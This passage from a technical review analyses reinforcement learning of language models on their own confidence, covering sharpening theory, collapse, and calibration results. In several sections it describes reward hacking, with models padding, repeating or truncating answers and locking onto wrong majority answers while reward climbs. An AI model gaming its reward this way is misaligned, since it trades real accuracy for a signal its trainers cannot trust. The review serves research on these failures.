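The minimum on η is harder to defend for ordinary gradient steps. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the expected update for a problem with two possible answers and three samples per group. If one answer has probability p, its logit moves by the learning rate times

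p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Whichever answer has more than half the probability gains, and the movement fades as p approaches one. Near certainty, each step removes an amount of error proportional to the error squared. The error then shrinks roughly like one over the number of steps, and η falls toward zero with it. For GRPO with any odd group size K, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, derive an expected update proportional to

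p(1 − p) E[ sign(C − K/2) √(C(K − C)) / K ],

where p is the probability of the correct answer and C is the number of correct answers in the group. The square root is zero whenever all the answers agree or all are wrong, so this update fades too. In these simplified models, single gradient steps reach the same end point as exact updates, but the geometric rate doesn't follow.

He and colleagues' measurements fall between the two laws. They trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per step, and the top answer's share rose from between 7% and 15% at the first step to between 98.5% and 99.8% at step 50. The remaining error roughly halved between steps 20 and 25. Continued halving every five steps would have reduced it about 64-fold between steps 20 and 50, while the one-over-steps law would have reduced it about sevenfold. The actual reductions were between 11-fold and 44-fold.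 This may be because common optimizers such as Adam rescale each gradient by its recent size, so the steps don't shrink as fast as the gradient. These measurements can't test the predicted rate itself, because He and colleagues' default settings have no KL penalty and therefore no β.

These runs also support the assumption of a stable majority only for very large groups. The top answer never changed with 1,024 samples, but the default group size is eight. An answer with a 6.6% share, the lowest starting value of the four, appears in only about 42% of groups of eight. Early rewards will often go to other answers, and chance can decide which one gets ahead. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves convergence to a single answer, but the proof averages the vote over all possible groups and solves each update exactly, so it does not cover the random votes in real training.

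In another experiment, He and colleagues sampled eight answers for each of 1,024 prompts, computed the majority-vote rewards once, and used them for 1,024 updates. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1.0, while accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell to zero. Gradient steps can therefore reach the optimum for a fixed vote, at least on the training prompts, but doing so can destroy the model's accuracy.

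### A common formula and its sign factor

He and colleagues extend their analysis to other rewards with a single formula:

r(y) = ψ( (σ / |I|) Σ H(qᵢ, πᵢ) ).

Here H is the cross-entropy between an anchor distribution qᵢ and the model's distribution πᵢ. The sum runs over a set I, which contains either every token position or a single entry for the whole answer. The sign σ is +1 or −1, and ψ is an increasing function that changes the spacing of the scores but not their order.

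| Reward | Anchor | σ | Transformation ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Uniform over the vocabulary | +1 | Subtract log V |
| Negative token entropy | The model's own distribution | −1 | None |
| Average log-probability | All weight on the sampled token | −1 | None |
| Sequence probability | All weight on the sampled token | −1 | Exponential of the sum |
| Majority vote | All weight on the sampled answer | −1 | Exponential |

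The majority vote is treated as a distribution that puts all the weight on the model's most probable answer. A real vote matches this only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

All five rewards in the table favour certainty, whatever the sign of σ. The sign depends on the anchor, because certainty raises cross-entropy from a uniform anchor and lowers it from a peaked one. Reversing σ while keeping the same anchor punishes certainty. IRIS does this by rewarding negative self-certainty, which has a uniform anchor and σ = −1.

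He and colleagues use the framework mainly to argue that, under rewards with σ = −1, a more probable output always scores higher than a less probable one. The ratio formula then widens the gap between them each round. Sequence probability always ranks outputs this way, but average log-probability may not when their lengths differ. A 10-token output with a total log-probability of −5 averages −0.5, and a 100-token output with a total of −20 averages −0.2, so the second scores higher even though the first is over three million times as probable. Token entropy can reverse the order even for outputs of the same length.

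### An example with two tokens

Suppose a model writes two tokens. The first is *a* with probability 0.4 or *b* with probability 0.6. The two options for the second token have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 after *a*, and 0.5 each after *b*.

| Output | Probability | Sum of token entropies | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then the likelier token | 0.36 | 1.00 | −1.02 |
| a, then the less likely token | 0.04 | 1.00 | −3.22 |
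| b, then either token | 0.30 each | 1.37 | −1.20 |

Token entropy at a position does not depend on which token is sampled there, so both outputs that start with *a* get the same score, which is higher than the score of the outputs that start with *b*. The least probable output, with probability 0.04, therefore scores higher than outputs with probability 0.30. A policy gradient on this reward raises the probability of *a* but does not change how probability is split between the tokens that follow, because the last token cannot change the score. Self-certainty has the same effect here because its value at the second position is 0.51 after *a* and zero after *b*.

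Log-probability narrowly favours the other branch, with an expected value of −1.20 for outputs that start with b and −1.24 for those that start with a. If one follows the expected gradient in small steps, with a separate logit for each choice, the probability of b rises from 0.600 to about 0.607 and then falls. It falls because training also sharpens the 0.9/0.1 split after a, which raises the score of that branch until it overtakes the other. Training ends on the output that was most probable at the start, when its probability was 0.36.

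Now suppose the final answer depends only on the first token. A majority vote favours b, which has 60% of the probability, so rewarding agreement with the vote increases b's probability in expectation. Rewarding low token entropy favours a instead, so the two rewards push the same starting model toward opposite answers.

Majority voting amplifies the model's initial preference among answers, and total log-probability eventually amplifies a preference among complete outputs. Token entropy and self-certainty amplify prefixes after which the model is certain. Those may often be the prefixes the model already prefers, but the formulas don't guarantee this, which complicates He and colleagues' conclusion that all intrinsic rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution. Yang and colleagues similarly warn in their survey that different measures of uncertainty may not rank outputs consistently.

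In longer text, a model steered toward predictable continuations can also meet that goal by merely repeating itself. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded a small model for low token entropy, it soon produced the same character for every prompt.

### What the policy gradient leaves out

Negative token entropy and log-probability have the same average over all outputs in the example, −1.219, but rewarding them shifts the first token's probabilities in opposite directions. The difference comes from the gradient of the score, which the policy gradient omits. This term averages to zero for log-probability but not for token entropy.

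| Update | Push on the logit of a | Push on the likelier token after a |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on negative token entropy | +0.088 | 0 |
| Direct gradient of negative token entropy | −0.097 | +0.079 |
| Sum of these two | −0.009 | +0.079 |
| Policy gradient on log-probability | −0.009 | +0.079 |

The direct gradient sharpens the model's token distribution at each position in the sampled text. It raises the probability of the likelier token at the first position and again after the token a, without comparing outputs. A model can therefore raise its score just by strengthening its existing token preferences. A policy gradient can raise the score only if the samples differ, because it works by making some samples more common than others.

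This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model collapsed when they optimized self-certainty directly, but trained stably and reached better accuracy with Intuitor's policy gradient. They conclude that using self-certainty only as a relative weight mitigates reward hacking. Their comparison supports this for the length of the runs, but it can't show that the policy gradient always prevents collapse. The log-probability example has no direct gradient, and it still ends with a single output.

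### Small differences and the group's spread

GRPO divides each group's reward differences by their standard deviation, s. Maximizing r/s, where r is the raw reward, with a KL penalty of coefficient β is equivalent to maximizing r with a coefficient of βs, so a small s weakens the penalty relative to the raw reward. With Intuitor's β of 0.005 and an s of 0.1, the effective coefficient is 0.0005. As training makes the samples more alike in confidence, s shrinks, so the penalty is weakest when the remaining differences in confidence matter least.

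If four of ten outputs from the two-token model start with a and six start with b, the entropy reward gives advantages of +1.22 for a and −0.82 for b. If the split after b were 0.89/0.11 instead of 0.5/0.5, the entropy gap between the branches would be about 17 times smaller, but the advantages would be the same. The model would then be almost equally certain after either token, yet the update would push it toward a just as strongly.

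Under majority voting, the penalty for each dissenting answer grows as dissent becomes rarer. If seven of eight answers agree, each majority answer gets an advantage of +0.38 and the dissenting answer gets −2.65. If 63 of 64 agree, these become +0.13 and −7.94. *JURY-RL* (2026) describes the limit, in which the majority's advantages go to zero and the penalties for dissent grow without bound, and argues that this drives entropy collapse by suppressing exploration. In a finite group of K answers, though, the penalty can't exceed √(K − 1), and a unanimous group produces no update. Confidence scores rarely tie, so they can keep producing updates even when all the answers agree.

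Dividing by the spread may also change little except the speed. In Ding's calculation for groups of three, it makes the expected update about 2.1 times as large as subtracting the mean alone does, with exactly the same dependence on p. For larger groups, the two updates depend on p differently.

### Sharpening as a theory of self-improvement

Self-training can't create information a model lacks, but Huang and colleagues propose that it can improve the model without outside feedback by making good answers the model already contains easier to sample. Ordinary sampling may rarely produce these answers, and searching for them can be hard. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case. Training can do this search in advance and store the result in the model's parameters. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening, and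 count a model as sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives at least 1 − δ of its probability to the base model's most probable responses.

The two-token model shows why the search can be useful. Greedy decoding picks b first and ends with an output of probability 0.30, although the most probable output has probability 0.36. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable response once that response has more than half the probability. A model used with greedy decoding therefore gets the full benefit long before its entropy reaches zero. Any further narrowing toward that response makes the model's samples less varied without changing its greedy output.

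According to the theory, the number of samples needed for sharpening must, in the worst case, grow in proportion to the average of 1/π_base(y*), where y* is the most probable response. This average is about 2.8 in the example, but it would be 10²⁰ if that response had a probability of 10⁻²⁰, which is not unusual for long text. Huang and colleagues address this with a weaker definition of sharpening that accepts near-best responses, and with reinforcement learning methods that explore actively.

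Near ties are a separate difficulty for the reinforcement learning version. If the most probable response is only 1% more probable than the next, the power 1 + 1/β has to reach about 460 before the ratio between them is 99 to 1, which requires a β of about 0.002. With β that small, responses only slightly less probable than the top one almost disappear, even if they are just as good.

The theory assumes that the most probable response is a good one. To support this, Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per prompt and chose the one with the highest log-probability under the base model. This best-of-N selection often beat greedy decoding across seven models and six tasks. The evidence is limited to those models and tasks, and a model that is confident in a wrong answer would sharpen toward that answer just as well.

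Their reward also comes from the fixed base model, so the end point is known before training begins. When the current policy supplies the reward, the target can change during training. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with a frozen copy showed that freezing the scorer is not enough by itself.

### Many prompts in one network

The results so far treat each prompt separately and predict that the model will settle on an answer for each prompt independently. But in severe collapse, a model gives the same answer to every prompt. Ding explains this with a model of N yes-or-no problems in which the logit for problem i is uᵢ + λv, where uᵢ is specific to that problem, v is shared by all the problems, and λ is the coupling strength.

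Suppose half the problems lean toward "yes" at 60/40 and half lean toward "no" by the same margin, so their pushes on v cancel. If sampling noise shifts all of them toward "yes" by two percentage points, the yes-leaning problems push v by 0.057 in Ding's formula and the others by −0.039. The net push is toward "yes", so the shift grows. A small common shift grows only while the problems are undecided, which in the three-sample case means the preferred answer has a probability below about 79%. Above that level, the shift shrinks.

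Collapse is then a race. Each problem receives only 1/N of the training signal for its own parameter, so with more problems each one takes longer to become decided, while the shared shift grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. The problems all converge on one answer when N exceeds roughly

ln(1/δ) / ( λ² ln(F*/F₀) ),

where δ is the size of the initial random shift, F₀ is the value of p(1 − p)(2p − 1) at the starting confidence and F* is its maximum, 0.096. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the threshold is about 660 problems if each starts at 60/40, and about 3,400 if each starts at 70/30.

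Ding's simulations of this model agree with the formula. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The quantitative predictions for the Transformer ranked training runs by their risk of collapse but underestimated that risk, and they matched the outcome no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse.

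## Early gains and later collapse in language models

When researchers reward a language model for its own certainty, accuracy usually rises for the first few dozen updates. If training continues, accuracy usually falls, sometimes to well below where it started. Researchers disagree about whether the method works, partly because they stopped training at different points.

### The positive results

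Zhao and colleagues trained two base models (which have had only pretraining), Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They compared Intuitor with GRPO using the true answers and, for the larger model, also with GRPO using majority votes. The table gives the larger model's accuracy.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO, true answers | GRPO, majority vote | Intuitor |
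|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 29.9% | 41.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 37.7% | 40.3% | 39.8% | 37.9% |

Zhao and colleagues say in the abstract of the version published in 2026 that Intuitor matches GRPO in mathematics and generalizes better to code. "Matches" is a slight overstatement, since Intuitor ends 2.4 to 3.4 points behind GRPO on the two mathematics benchmarks. The programming result is more surprising, because training used only mathematics and GRPO brought no gain on LiveCodeBench.

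Intuitor also learned quickly. After ten updates it had reached 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, ahead of GRPO's 75.8% and 59.6%. Both scores were slightly higher than Intuitor's scores at the end of training, so the remaining 48 updates did not improve its mathematics scores.

The gains also appeared in other models. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 67.4% to 77.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.8% under GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 43.6% to 47.6%, and OLMo-2-7B from 30.2% to 37.2%, both slightly short of GRPO. OLMo-2's training data are public, which reduces the worry that the model had already seen the test problems. Training with a random reward of zero or one severely degraded Qwen2.5-3B, so arbitrary updates don't explain the gains. However, Intuitor failed on the version of Llama-3.2-3B without instruction tuning, whose accuracy stayed near zero.

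Agarwal and colleagues also reported that rewarding low entropy improved reasoning, using a method called EM-RL, as did Prabhudesai and colleagues with one called RENT. A paper by He and colleagues classes RENT as a method focused on test-time training, in which a model trains on unlabelled questions from the domain used to evaluate it.

*No Free Lunch* compared these rewards under the same conditions. Its experiments used the same 7,500 MATH problems, with 128 problems per update and eight answers per problem. The table shows accuracy on MATH500.

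| Model | Reward | Start | 20 updates | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Low token entropy | 52.4% | 54.0% | collapsed | – | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Low token entropy | 58.7% | 72.0% | 74.8% | 72.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-certainty | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
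| Qwen3-4B | Low token entropy | 59.1% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Self-certainty | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Low token entropy | 53.2% | 66.8% | 68.0% | 70.0% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Low token entropy | 63.6% | 61.9% | 52.4% | collapsed | – |

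Qwen3-4B made a large gain of 20 points, and the mathematics model still scored well above its starting point after 80 updates with either reward. The entropy reward did much better than self-certainty on the Qwen3 models, but Qwen2.5-3B collapsed within 40 updates when trained with it. In the runs marked as collapsed, gradients became extremely large and responses suddenly became very short.

### What the model learns early on

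Much of the early gain seems to come from learning to give answers in a form the grader can read. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2% on GSM8K. Intuitor raised this to 71.1%, and GRPO to 74.7%. Intuitor's 58 updates without reference answers can hardly have taught the model arithmetic, so it must have had most of this ability already. The MMLU-Pro result also supports this explanation. It was the only benchmark on which Zhao and colleagues did not use the chat format, and Intuitor improved the 3-billion-parameter model's score by only 0.2 points.

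*No Free Lunch* counted right and wrong answers separately from right and wrong formats. Qwen2.5-3B began with 291 right answers out of about 500, but 31 of them were in the wrong format. After 20 updates with an internal reward it had 289 right answers, and only one was in the wrong format. Its graded accuracy had risen although it was solving no more problems than before. After 40 updates it had 261 right answers. (The paper says 235, which is actually the number of wrong answers.)

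Response length also matters. The evaluation allowed 3,072 tokens for MATH500 and 20,480 for AIME 2025, a harder competition. With the entropy reward, Qwen3-4B gained almost 20 points on MATH500 over 80 updates. On AIME, it rose from 50.0% to 61.5% in the first 20 updates and then fell to 30.8%. Each AIME question is worth about four points, so the model lost about eight questions. A model that learns to finish within a tight limit can score higher on MATH500 while getting worse at problems that need long reasoning.

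The paper links both the early gains and the later collapse to 14 "transitional words", including "but", "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Models tend to be uncertain where these words occur, so rewarding certainty makes the words rarer. At first this stops needless checking. In one example, before training with the entropy reward, Qwen3-1.7B finds the correct product of eight sines after about 2,900 tokens, but keeps questioning it until it runs out of space. Later in training, the model also skips checks that it needs. After 80 updates, it adds five coefficients incorrectly in a polynomial problem and gives the result as its final answer.

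The frequency of transitional words supports only part of this account. Under self-certainty training, it fell from 0.054 to 0.034 in Qwen3-1.7B. In Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.053 to 0.044 in the first 20 updates and then barely changed. MATH500 accuracy continued to fall, from 57.1% to 52.2%, so a further loss of these words can't explain the later decline. The paper also doesn't test whether accuracy recovers when the words are restored.

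### Instruction-tuned models

On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, every reward in *No Free Lunch* had lowered MATH500 accuracy by the first checkpoint. *No Free Lunch* attributes this to low initial entropy and tests the idea by averaging the parameters of the base and instruction-tuned models in different proportions. The base model had an entropy of 0.812 and improved a lot under self-certainty training. A mixture with 15% of the instruction-tuned model had an entropy of 0.489 and still improved, but one with 20% had an entropy of 0.436 and gained little or nothing.

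However, mixing in the instruction-tuned model probably improves formatting as well as changing entropy, which would leave less for confidence training to fix. I would therefore expect the same pattern even if entropy had no causal effect.

The conclusion also doesn't hold for every model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved by four points on competition problems in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The Qwen3 models in *No Free Lunch* may be another exception. The paper calls them base models but omits the "-Base" suffix that marks Qwen3's pretrained-only versions, and their long, self-questioning answers look like those of models already trained to reason.

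### Majority votes and the 1,000-step run

Majority voting worked as well as true answers as a reward for mathematics in Zhao and colleagues' table, but a model can earn the full reward on a prompt by giving the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong. Shafayat and colleagues' self-training method SRT (2025) uses this reward, and Jin and colleagues cite SRT as an example of reward hacking when the majority is wrong.

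He et al. followed this failure over a longer period. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, about 17,000 mathematics problems, using 64 problems per update, eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging over 32 answers to each question. Early on, training with the majority-vote reward matched or beat training with true answers on all three tests. Later, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Entropy also fell faster than in training with true answers.

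To test whether poor settings caused the collapse, He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the number of answers per problem, the KL penalty and the mini-batch size, which determines how many updates the trainer makes from one set of samples. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. With a mini-batch of one, the model collapsed within 20 steps, because most updates used rewards from an outdated policy. When they combined the most stable choices and trained for longer, apparently with the majority-vote reward, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

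He and colleagues first say this may reflect a fundamental limitation, and later state it as fact. Their Theorem 1 explains why the model should become certain, but not why it should become wrong. The longest run covers one small model and one dataset. Still, the result shows that careful tuning can delay collapse by hundreds of steps without preventing it. Their experiments with small training sets are an exception to the general pattern.

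### Why different rewards fail differently

He and colleagues also compared five rewards on the same model and data, tuning each separately. Sequence probability made answers too short, and both entropy-based rewards (token entropy and average log-probability) led to repetition. Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

The answers are short because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of about 0.35 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003. Cutting the reasoning therefore raises the reward far more than making each step slightly more certain.

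Averaging removes this penalty, but predictable padding then raises both entropy-based rewards, even if the original tokens become no more certain. Repeating earlier text is an easy way to add it.

Padding can raise self-certainty too, but He and colleagues suggest that this reward is less aggressive because it compares each distribution with a uniform one. More specifically, this may be because the reward depends on very unlikely tokens, so making the next word predictable does not reliably raise it. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that self-certainty gave low scores to repetitive answers. However, in He and colleagues' tuning experiments, self-certainty held steady across different numbers of answers per problem but improved the model little.

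A majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer. Two solutions that reach the same answer earn the same reward, however long or repetitive they are, so there is no direct incentive to pad or shorten the reasoning. Updates also stop on any prompt where all the sampled answers agree, but the model can still settle on wrong answers.

### Qwen, Llama and the role of entropy

The starting model affects how long training remains useful. He et al. trained four models with majority voting and tracked reward accuracy, the share of sampled answers that receive the same reward from the vote as they would from the true answer.

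| Starting model | Earlier training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pretraining only | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fine-tuned on reasoning examples | Reward accuracy stayed above 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pretraining only | Failed by step 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Fine-tuned on example responses | Improved at first, then collapsed |

He and colleagues conclude that Qwen models are fundamentally more stable than Llama models, but size could account for some of the difference. The Llama models in this comparison have about five times as many parameters, and in the group's wider set of experiments, smaller models lasted longer before collapsing. Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base, and a Llama-based model with 3 billion parameters lasted about 40 steps longer than its 8-billion-parameter version. Fine-tuning on worked examples helped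 in both families, which is harder to attribute to size.

*No Free Lunch* argues that high initial entropy gives a model room to improve, and that losing that entropy later damages reasoning. In He and colleagues' comparison, however, both base models began with higher entropy than their fine-tuned counterparts, yet had less accurate rewards and collapsed sooner. They infer that low entropy results from sharpening and does not determine whether training succeeds. In their account, success depends on whether the model's initial confidence favours correct answers.

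The comparison is good evidence against using initial entropy alone to predict success, but weaker evidence that falling entropy does no harm. Fine-tuning changes a model's knowledge as well as its entropy, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Low entropy produced by one process can also limit the next, because once all the samples are nearly the same, later training has few alternatives to select from.

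### The Model Collapse Step

He et al. propose using a model's time to collapse to predict how well it will respond to ordinary reinforcement learning. They train the model with majority voting and record the first step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%, which they call the Model Collapse Step.

Reward accuracy below 1% is a very late stage of failure. The measure counts the reward for a wrong minority answer as accurate, because that answer scores zero under both the majority vote and the answer key. In practice, reward accuracy can fall below 1% only when nearly all samples agree on wrong answers.

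The authors compared this measure with how much seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families improved on AIME 2024 after one pass of GRPO with true answers. Models that took longer to collapse generally gained more from training with true answers. The measure also predicted those gains at least as well as the gap between pass@256 and pass@1, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct.

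With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models failed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. He et al. estimate that this test requires generating 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs. Both estimates assume that every answer is the maximum length.

The measure has some problems:

- He and colleagues say that it needs no true answers, but they define it through reward accuracy, which requires them. Only the training itself is label-free. A practitioner without labels would need another sign of collapse, such as a vote that is always unanimous.
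- Three of the seven models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted more than 100. Much of the correlation could come from the difference between these two groups, which says little about how to choose between two similar models.
- Larger models often collapsed sooner in the wider experiments. Taken literally, the measure would favour Qwen3-1.7B-Base over Qwen3-4B-Base as a starting point.

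The test may still be useful for rejecting models that fail almost immediately.

### Code reasoning

In June 2026, Jin and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on Intuitor, tested whether confidence rewards work for programming. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems with four confidence rewards, sampling 16 programs per problem and using no KL penalty. They compared the results with those of GRPO rewarded for passing software tests, which reached 15.4% on LiveCodeBench after 100 updates.

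| Reward | Best accuracy | Accuracy at the end | Response length at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low token entropy | 16.6% (update 30) | 13.9% (update 160) | About 8,100 tokens |
| Average log-probability | 15.1% (update 50) | 13.9% (update 170) | About 8,000 tokens |
| Top-two gap | 15.0% (update 40) | 13.3% (update 150) | About 8,180 tokens |
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (update 50) | 9.3% (update 200) | Under 650 tokens |

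All four rewards were competitive early on, and token entropy briefly beat GRPO by 1.2 points at update 100. The benchmark has only 279 problems, so that lead amounts to about three problems. When the models could write up to 16,000 tokens, GRPO led clearly at update 80, with 17.9% against 14.7% for average log-probability and 14.0% for token entropy.

The models failed in two opposite ways, producing either very short or very long responses. In Jin and colleagues' main results, all four rewards shortened responses to about 1,000 tokens or fewer by update 100. In their appendix, responses under three of the rewards ended near the 8,192-token limit with almost no entropy, as in the table. Either responses shrank before growing again, or the figures come from different runs. With 8 or 12 samples per problem instead of 16, training with the same three rewards ended in short responses. Both outcomes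 are possible because a model can raise an average by dropping uncertain tokens or by adding predictable ones.

By update 100, the model was also writing out much less of its reasoning. A measure of how often it used reasoning words fell from 12.5 to between 4.2 and 5.3, compared with 11.4 under GRPO. The repetition rate rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030.

Collapse also occurred in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, where all four rewards behaved similarly, and in Qwen3-4B, where self-certainty and token entropy kept responses longer and performed better than the other two. The ranking of rewards therefore depends on the model and the task. Self-certainty declined slowly in He and colleagues' mathematics experiments but finished last here, and its rank in *No Free Lunch* changed from one Qwen model to another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is also the model that remained stable under majority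 voting on mathematics, so a good starting model doesn't make every confidence reward safe.

Jin and colleagues then asked whether a short period of confidence training could prepare a model for GRPO. They took models from different points in that training and gave each 40 GRPO updates with real software tests. The model from update 50 of self-certainty training reached 15.1%, about the same as GRPO without the preparation. The model from update 105 reached only 12.0%.

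They say GRPO cannot recover from the damage at late checkpoints, but their other results are less consistent. Starting from update 105 of token-entropy training, GRPO brought accuracy back up to 14.8%, even though that model's entropy had also collapsed. With average log-probability, where entropy was lowest, accuracy briefly reached 13.9% and then fell to 12.9%. Severe collapse makes recovery harder, but low entropy alone doesn't determine whether a model recovers.

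Zhao and colleagues had a more favourable result in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B scored 67.2% on MATH500 after one pass of Intuitor followed by one pass of GRPO, compared with 64.4% after two passes of GRPO. Intuitor may have helped by fixing the format first. The model in the code experiment could already write long reasoned answers, so it had less to gain.

### Live and frozen scoring

Zhao and colleagues argue that Intuitor avoids reward hacking because the current policy computes the score. In their comparison, a policy trained with a frozen scorer learned to append an already solved problem to its answers, while the run scored by the current policy remained stable.

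Easy extra text keeps raising average certainty when the scorer is frozen, but it may lose its advantage with a live scorer because certainty on ordinary answers can rise during training.

A model's behaviour can still collapse under live scoring, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with larger models. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B already tended to solve the given problem and then start an unrelated one. This tendency grew stronger under the original Intuitor settings, and the model's behaviour collapsed. The researchers had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more answers to make training stable.

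*No Free Lunch* also used live self-certainty on Qwen2.5-3B and the same MATH problems, and accuracy fell to 49.6% after 60 updates. Zhao and colleagues reported 61.2% after 58. The difference may come from the training settings. Zhao and colleagues lowered the learning rate toward the end of the run, which would slow a late decline. Their main text and their table of settings differ by a factor of ten on both the learning rate and the KL penalty, so another group could easily have trained with different values.

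The code experiments also used live scoring, and self-certainty still fell from 15.2% to 9.3%. Live scoring prevented one exploit in one comparison and may be safer than a frozen scorer in general, but the later collapses contradict the broader claim that it prevents reward exploitation. Updating the scorer keeps it matched to the policy but adds no information about whether the answers are right.

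## Overconfidence: when certainty rises and accuracy does not

A language model is well calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. An overconfident model is right less often than its confidence implies. Rewarding a model for its certainty raises its confidence whether or not its answers improve, so a calibrated model becomes overconfident unless its accuracy rises as much.

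### Calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) |accₘ − confₘ|.

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, accₘ is the share that are correct, and confₘ is their average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Contribution to ECE |
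|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 |
| Low confidence | 40 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15 and overall accuracy is 64%. If training raises every confidence to 0.99 without changing any answers, accuracy stays at 64% but the ECE rises to 0.35.

ECE can improve just because accuracy rises, even if the model's confidence doesn't change. If accuracy climbs to 80% while confidence stays at 0.99, ECE falls to 0.19, although the model is still nearly certain of every answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) warns about this effect and also reports a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. In this example, that version would fall by just as much.

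A model can also have a low ECE even when its confidence is useless for spotting errors. A model with 64% accuracy that assigns 0.64 to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to check. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

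Rescaling a model's confidence can change its calibration without changing how it ranks candidate answers. *C-voting* (2026) picks the most confident of several candidate solutions to a puzzle. Changing the temperature that divides the logits altered the expected calibration error (ECE) but barely affected accuracy, because the method depends only on the order of the candidates by confidence.

### Three kinds of confidence

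Papers use "confidence" to mean low token entropy, a high probability on one final answer, or a number the model writes, such as "90% sure". A model can be confident in one of these senses but not in the others.

Low entropy is compatible with good calibration. If a model names 1,000 capital cities with a probability of 0.99 each and gets 990 right, its entropy is close to zero and its calibration is perfect. A model can also vary its wording while being certain of a wrong answer. Suppose it has 1,000 equally probable ways to write a solution, all ending in 14 when the correct answer is 12. The entropy over whole outputs is 6.9 nats, but the probability of the answer 14 is one. A majority-vote reward can lead to this state because it depends only on the final answer.

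Rewarding a model for token certainty need not make it claim more confidence in words, because a stated confidence is also text that the model generates. A model that always writes "50% sure" has almost no entropy at that point, so the reward can favour a predictable "50%" as much as a predictable "99%".

When a model reasons before answering, it has usually committed to an answer before it writes the final one, so the answer's tokens have high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured this for a model trained to answer questions from several passages of text. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.36, which is very poor, but its AUROC of 0.72 was the highest of the confidence measures compared on that task. On mathematics, the AUROC was only 0.52.

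### Training on one problem at a time

He et al. tested whether confidence training corrects wrong answers or only strengthens the model's existing answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH500 problems. Each run lasted 100 epochs, with eight sampled answers per update and average log-probability as the reward.

The model's greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more certain of its original answer, whether right or wrong.

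The outcome seemed to depend on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually right. That sample was usually right on the two problems that improved, but alternated between right and wrong on the one that got worse. He et al. treat this as the key factor. It describes the runs well but isn't a forecast, because they measured it during training, when the policy was already moving toward its final answer.

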